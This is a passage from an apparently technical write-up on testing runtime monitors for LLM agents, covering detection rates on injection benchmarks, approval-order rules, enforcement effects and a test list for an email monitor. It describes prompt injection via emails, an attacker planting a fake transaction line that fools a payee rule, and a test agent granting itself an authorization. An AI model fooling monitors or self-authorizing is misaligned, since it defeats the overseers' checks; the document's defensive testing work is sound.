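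On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the benign runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common attacks are. If one session in 100 contained a successful attack and the rest were benign, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls.

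The rules did even worse on R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. The harm there is mostly in what the agent writes, such as dangerous advice, and a rule about the order of calls can't detect it.

The rules did poorly at separating attacks from normal work mainly because the recordings contain almost no approvals. A search of tool names found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, and found them in only 6 of the STAC attacks and 2 of the R-Judge records. Without approvals, each rule only flags risky actions, and a keyword search would produce the same alarms. The three collections also lack real times and structured state changes, so they can't be used to test rules about deadlines or the state of an account.

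The keyword script also misclassified some tools. At first it treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement and therefore as an approval. The name `invite_user_to_slack` contains those letters, so adding someone to a Slack workspace suppressed every later alarm in that run. After the researchers fixed this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The final script chose the right main category for 47 of 54 tools the researchers labeled by hand.

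### Rules that use the data in the recordings

The recordings contain some useful history. In one legitimate banking run, the agent reads an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays an account that appears in them. In the corresponding attack, the agent calls the same tools in the same order but pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can therefore flag transfers to payees that have never appeared in the account data.

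On the banking tasks, this rule flagged 24.0% of benign runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule on transfers. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 benign runs, but recordings from all the models strongly support the direction of the change. Across those recordings, this rule removed false alarms in 75 of 700 benign banking runs. It can't add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

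An attacker can exploit the new rule by making their account look familiar. Inserting one line that named the attacker's account in the format of a genuine transaction record made the monitor accept 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. A revised rule trusted a payee only if the name came from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the inserted lines worked against this rule, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed.

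Before the researchers added the planted lines, the weak rule and the repaired rule gave identical results. A company that tests only on old recordings would have no reason to choose the repaired one. The tests also need to include some attacks by someone who knows the rule.

### What a recording must contain

Testing an order rule requires recordings of runs in which the required event comes first and runs in which it doesn't. Adding an approval field to the log isn't enough if nobody had a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve an action after the agent proposes it.

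For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched for approvals in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, whose policy requires agents to get confirmation before changing anything:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |
| Contains attacks | yes | yes | no |

The ideal test collection would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. Kekatos and colleagues also propose twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the states before and after the event, and a trust domain, which shows whether the data come from a trusted source.

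For the email rule, a recording has to show when mail text reached the model, who approved which message, where each message went and whether the mail tool succeeded. It should also mark refused calls, because a replay that treats a refused message as sent uses up an approval that the live monitor kept.

### Rules that nobody has stated

Complete recordings don't help much if nobody has written down what the agent may do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 give the agent no security or safety requirements, and 19 give only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" (85% in total). Only seven contain rules precise enough to check.

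Without a stated rule, a benchmark's correct answers can conflict. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, a question about whether a customer lead qualifies counts as a privacy violation, but in another task the agent is supposed to answer almost the same question. The researchers couldn't find a rule that fits both.

They then examined the policies for three benchmarks: τ²-bench, CAR-bench for voice assistants in cars, and MedAgentBench for medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy, so language models wrote one, partly with an automated version of the hazard analysis that Doshi and colleagues use. Together, the policies contained 126 requirements on the agent. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). The others concern matters such as tone, invented facts and judgement. For example, code can't reliably decide whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

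Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements need temporal logic or information-flow tracking, and all five are in the medical policy that language models wrote. The researchers' example of a simple order rule is one that blocks all other tools until the user has logged in. For most of the other requirements, the code only has to check a call's arguments against a database.

More than 5% of rules may depend on earlier events, because the database often contains the relevant history. An airline's cancellation tool, for example, can look up whether the passenger has already flown, so the monitor doesn't have to store the result of an earlier check. The study also counts user confirmation as a simple method, although a monitor has to store the confirmation unless the tool asks for it during the call. The email rule needs an automaton because an ordinary mail server doesn't record whether a message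 has reached the model or which reply a person has approved.

### Measuring what agents do after a refusal

Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the code that enforces these requirements. In the runs without enforcement, the same checks recorded violations but let the calls through. The table shows the results:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no enforcement | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
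|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With enforcement there were no violations, by design, and task success didn't fall. It rose by a statistically significant amount on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. On the 50 airline tasks, GPT-4o completed six more and GPT-5 one more, which could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents recover.

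In the tests of *LEANGUARD* with feedback, the overall change in success was small, but success rose by 4.4 percentage points for a model with 2 billion parameters and fell by 6.5 points for one with 27 billion. A company should therefore test a policy with the model it plans to use and repeat the tests when it changes models.

Recording violations without blocking them is also an easy way to try out a new policy on real work, because testers can read the alarms before blocking causes any user to lose a task. However, later alarms in a run are harder to interpret, because a blocking monitor would have changed the run after the first one.

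*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of refusals in a simulated medical evacuation. The agent had to deliver a casualty's record to a hospital but didn't know the rules about which hospitals could receive it. The monitor combined rules about places, earlier authorizations and the content of texts.

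In 400 simulated missions, a scripted agent without the monitor always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0%. The monitor blocked at least one call in 308 missions, and the agent still found a permitted way to deliver the record in 248 of them. In the other 60, no permitted hospital was within reach, so blocking the calls was correct. The agent typically made two extra tool calls with the monitor.

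The script helped the agent recover by specifying what to try after each kind of refusal. A language model may respond less sensibly. In a smaller test with Llama 3.2 3B, an injected instruction led to a violation in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. Twelve runs without a violation are weak evidence, since the 95% interval for the violation rate extends to 24.2%. The monitor also refused more calls in runs without an injection (4.6 on average) than in runs with one (2.4), so much of the disruption would fall on ordinary users.

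Checking each event added a negligible delay. The average was 5.2 microseconds, and 99% of checks took at most 13.3 microseconds. These times exclude the language model and the network. A guard that queries a language model or waits for a person takes far longer, so testers should measure such guards separately.

### Comparing monitors and finding bugs

In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues also ran two established monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, on the same events from 18 traces. Their own monitor and MonPoly found violations of the rules about earlier events at the same six points. DejaVu found five of these and missed the sixth, where an aircraft had all its clearances but left more than an hour after an urgent casualty was reported. The basic version of DejaVu can't express time limits, so the researchers had given it a rule about order only, which the flight satisfied.

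The monitors gave different results because they had different rules, and each applied its rules correctly. Two email monitors would differ in the same way if one required an approval from the last ten minutes and the other checked only that the approval came before the email. Comparing monitors is still useful because it revealed that the researchers' export had placed an event at the wrong time.

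Other tests found more serious bugs. One was that the monitor looked up an authorization under one name when the agent sent a record directly and under another when it opened a data channel. The hand-written attack on the channel didn't reveal this, because it included no authorization and the monitor correctly refused it. Randomly generated variations did, because the monitor also refused all 33 compliant runs that opened a channel with a valid authorization. Every test of a forbidden trace should therefore have a permitted counterpart that differs only in the relevant detail.

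Three tools also let the agent create, copy or summarize a record in a forbidden place without triggering a check. The researchers now test every tool that can place a record, checking that each forbidden attempt is refused. In another test, the agent granted itself an authorization and then used it. The monitor now records who issued each authorization and ignores those from the agent.

### A test list for the email rule

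The following tests are for the guarded email automaton with a register for the approved recipient. They should use a substitute mail tool that records messages without sending them.

The first group of traces covers every transition. Three live states and four events give 12 cells in the transition table, and the guard on the recipient splits one of them in two, so the group needs 13 short traces. The monitor might correctly permit or block the last event and still move to the wrong state, so each trace should end by proposing two messages to the same outside address, using the approved address if there is one. Both messages go out in Clean, only the first in Approved, and neither in Sensitive. The four cells in the Error row need a replay, since a working monitor never enters Error.

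The next tests cover boundary values, repeated and reordered calls, and failures. Each starts with `read_mail`:

| Type | What happens next | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| boundary | approve caterer; write to the same address with its domain in capitals | message goes out |
| boundary | approve caterer; write to caterer with a stranger in BCC | monitor refuses |
| boundary | write to `bob@company.example.attacker.example` | monitor refuses |
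| repeated | approve caterer twice; write to caterer twice | only the first message goes out |
| repeated | approve caterer; propose two messages to caterer at once | only one goes out |
| reordered | approve caterer; read mail; write to caterer | monitor refuses |
| reordered | approve caterer; approve florist; write to caterer | monitor refuses |
| failed | approve caterer; mail server rejects the message; try again | second attempt goes out |
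| failed | approve caterer; sending times out; try again | monitor refuses the second attempt |
| failed | person declines; write to caterer | monitor refuses |

The tests with a rejected message and a timeout assume that the monitor reserves the approval before sending. If approvals expire, the list also needs one message sent just before the deadline and one sent just after it. If an approval covers a particular text, the list needs a message that differs from that text by a single character.

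A program can generate more tests by changing existing traces. In the replay study, Kekatos and colleagues moved events across time limits, changed identifiers, reordered events, inserted irrelevant ones and duplicated others. MonPoly gave the expected answer in all 780 tests, which shows that it evaluates the rules correctly but not that the rules stop real attacks. Anyone who adapts this method has to work out the expected answers again for each policy. For example, duplicating an event never changed the expected answer in their tests, but duplicating an approved outside message breaks the email rule.

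The tests should check the mailbox as well as the monitor's log. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes four runs of an agent that repairs computer systems. When an approval was missing or too old, the monitor blocked the repair, and the separate record of completed actions contained no entry for it. Likewise, tests of the email agent should confirm that a refused message never appears in the substitute mail tool. The same check should cover every other tool that can send text outside the company, including calendar invitations and web requests.

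The list also needs ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the inbox, answering a colleague and sending an approved order to the caterer. A monitor that refuses everything would pass every test where refusal is the correct result.

Developers can run the traces automatically on every build. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) does this for agents written in Java by expressing rules about sequences of steps as ordinary unit tests. If someone adds a BCC field to the mail tool but forgets to update the monitor, the BCC test fails before the new version reaches users.
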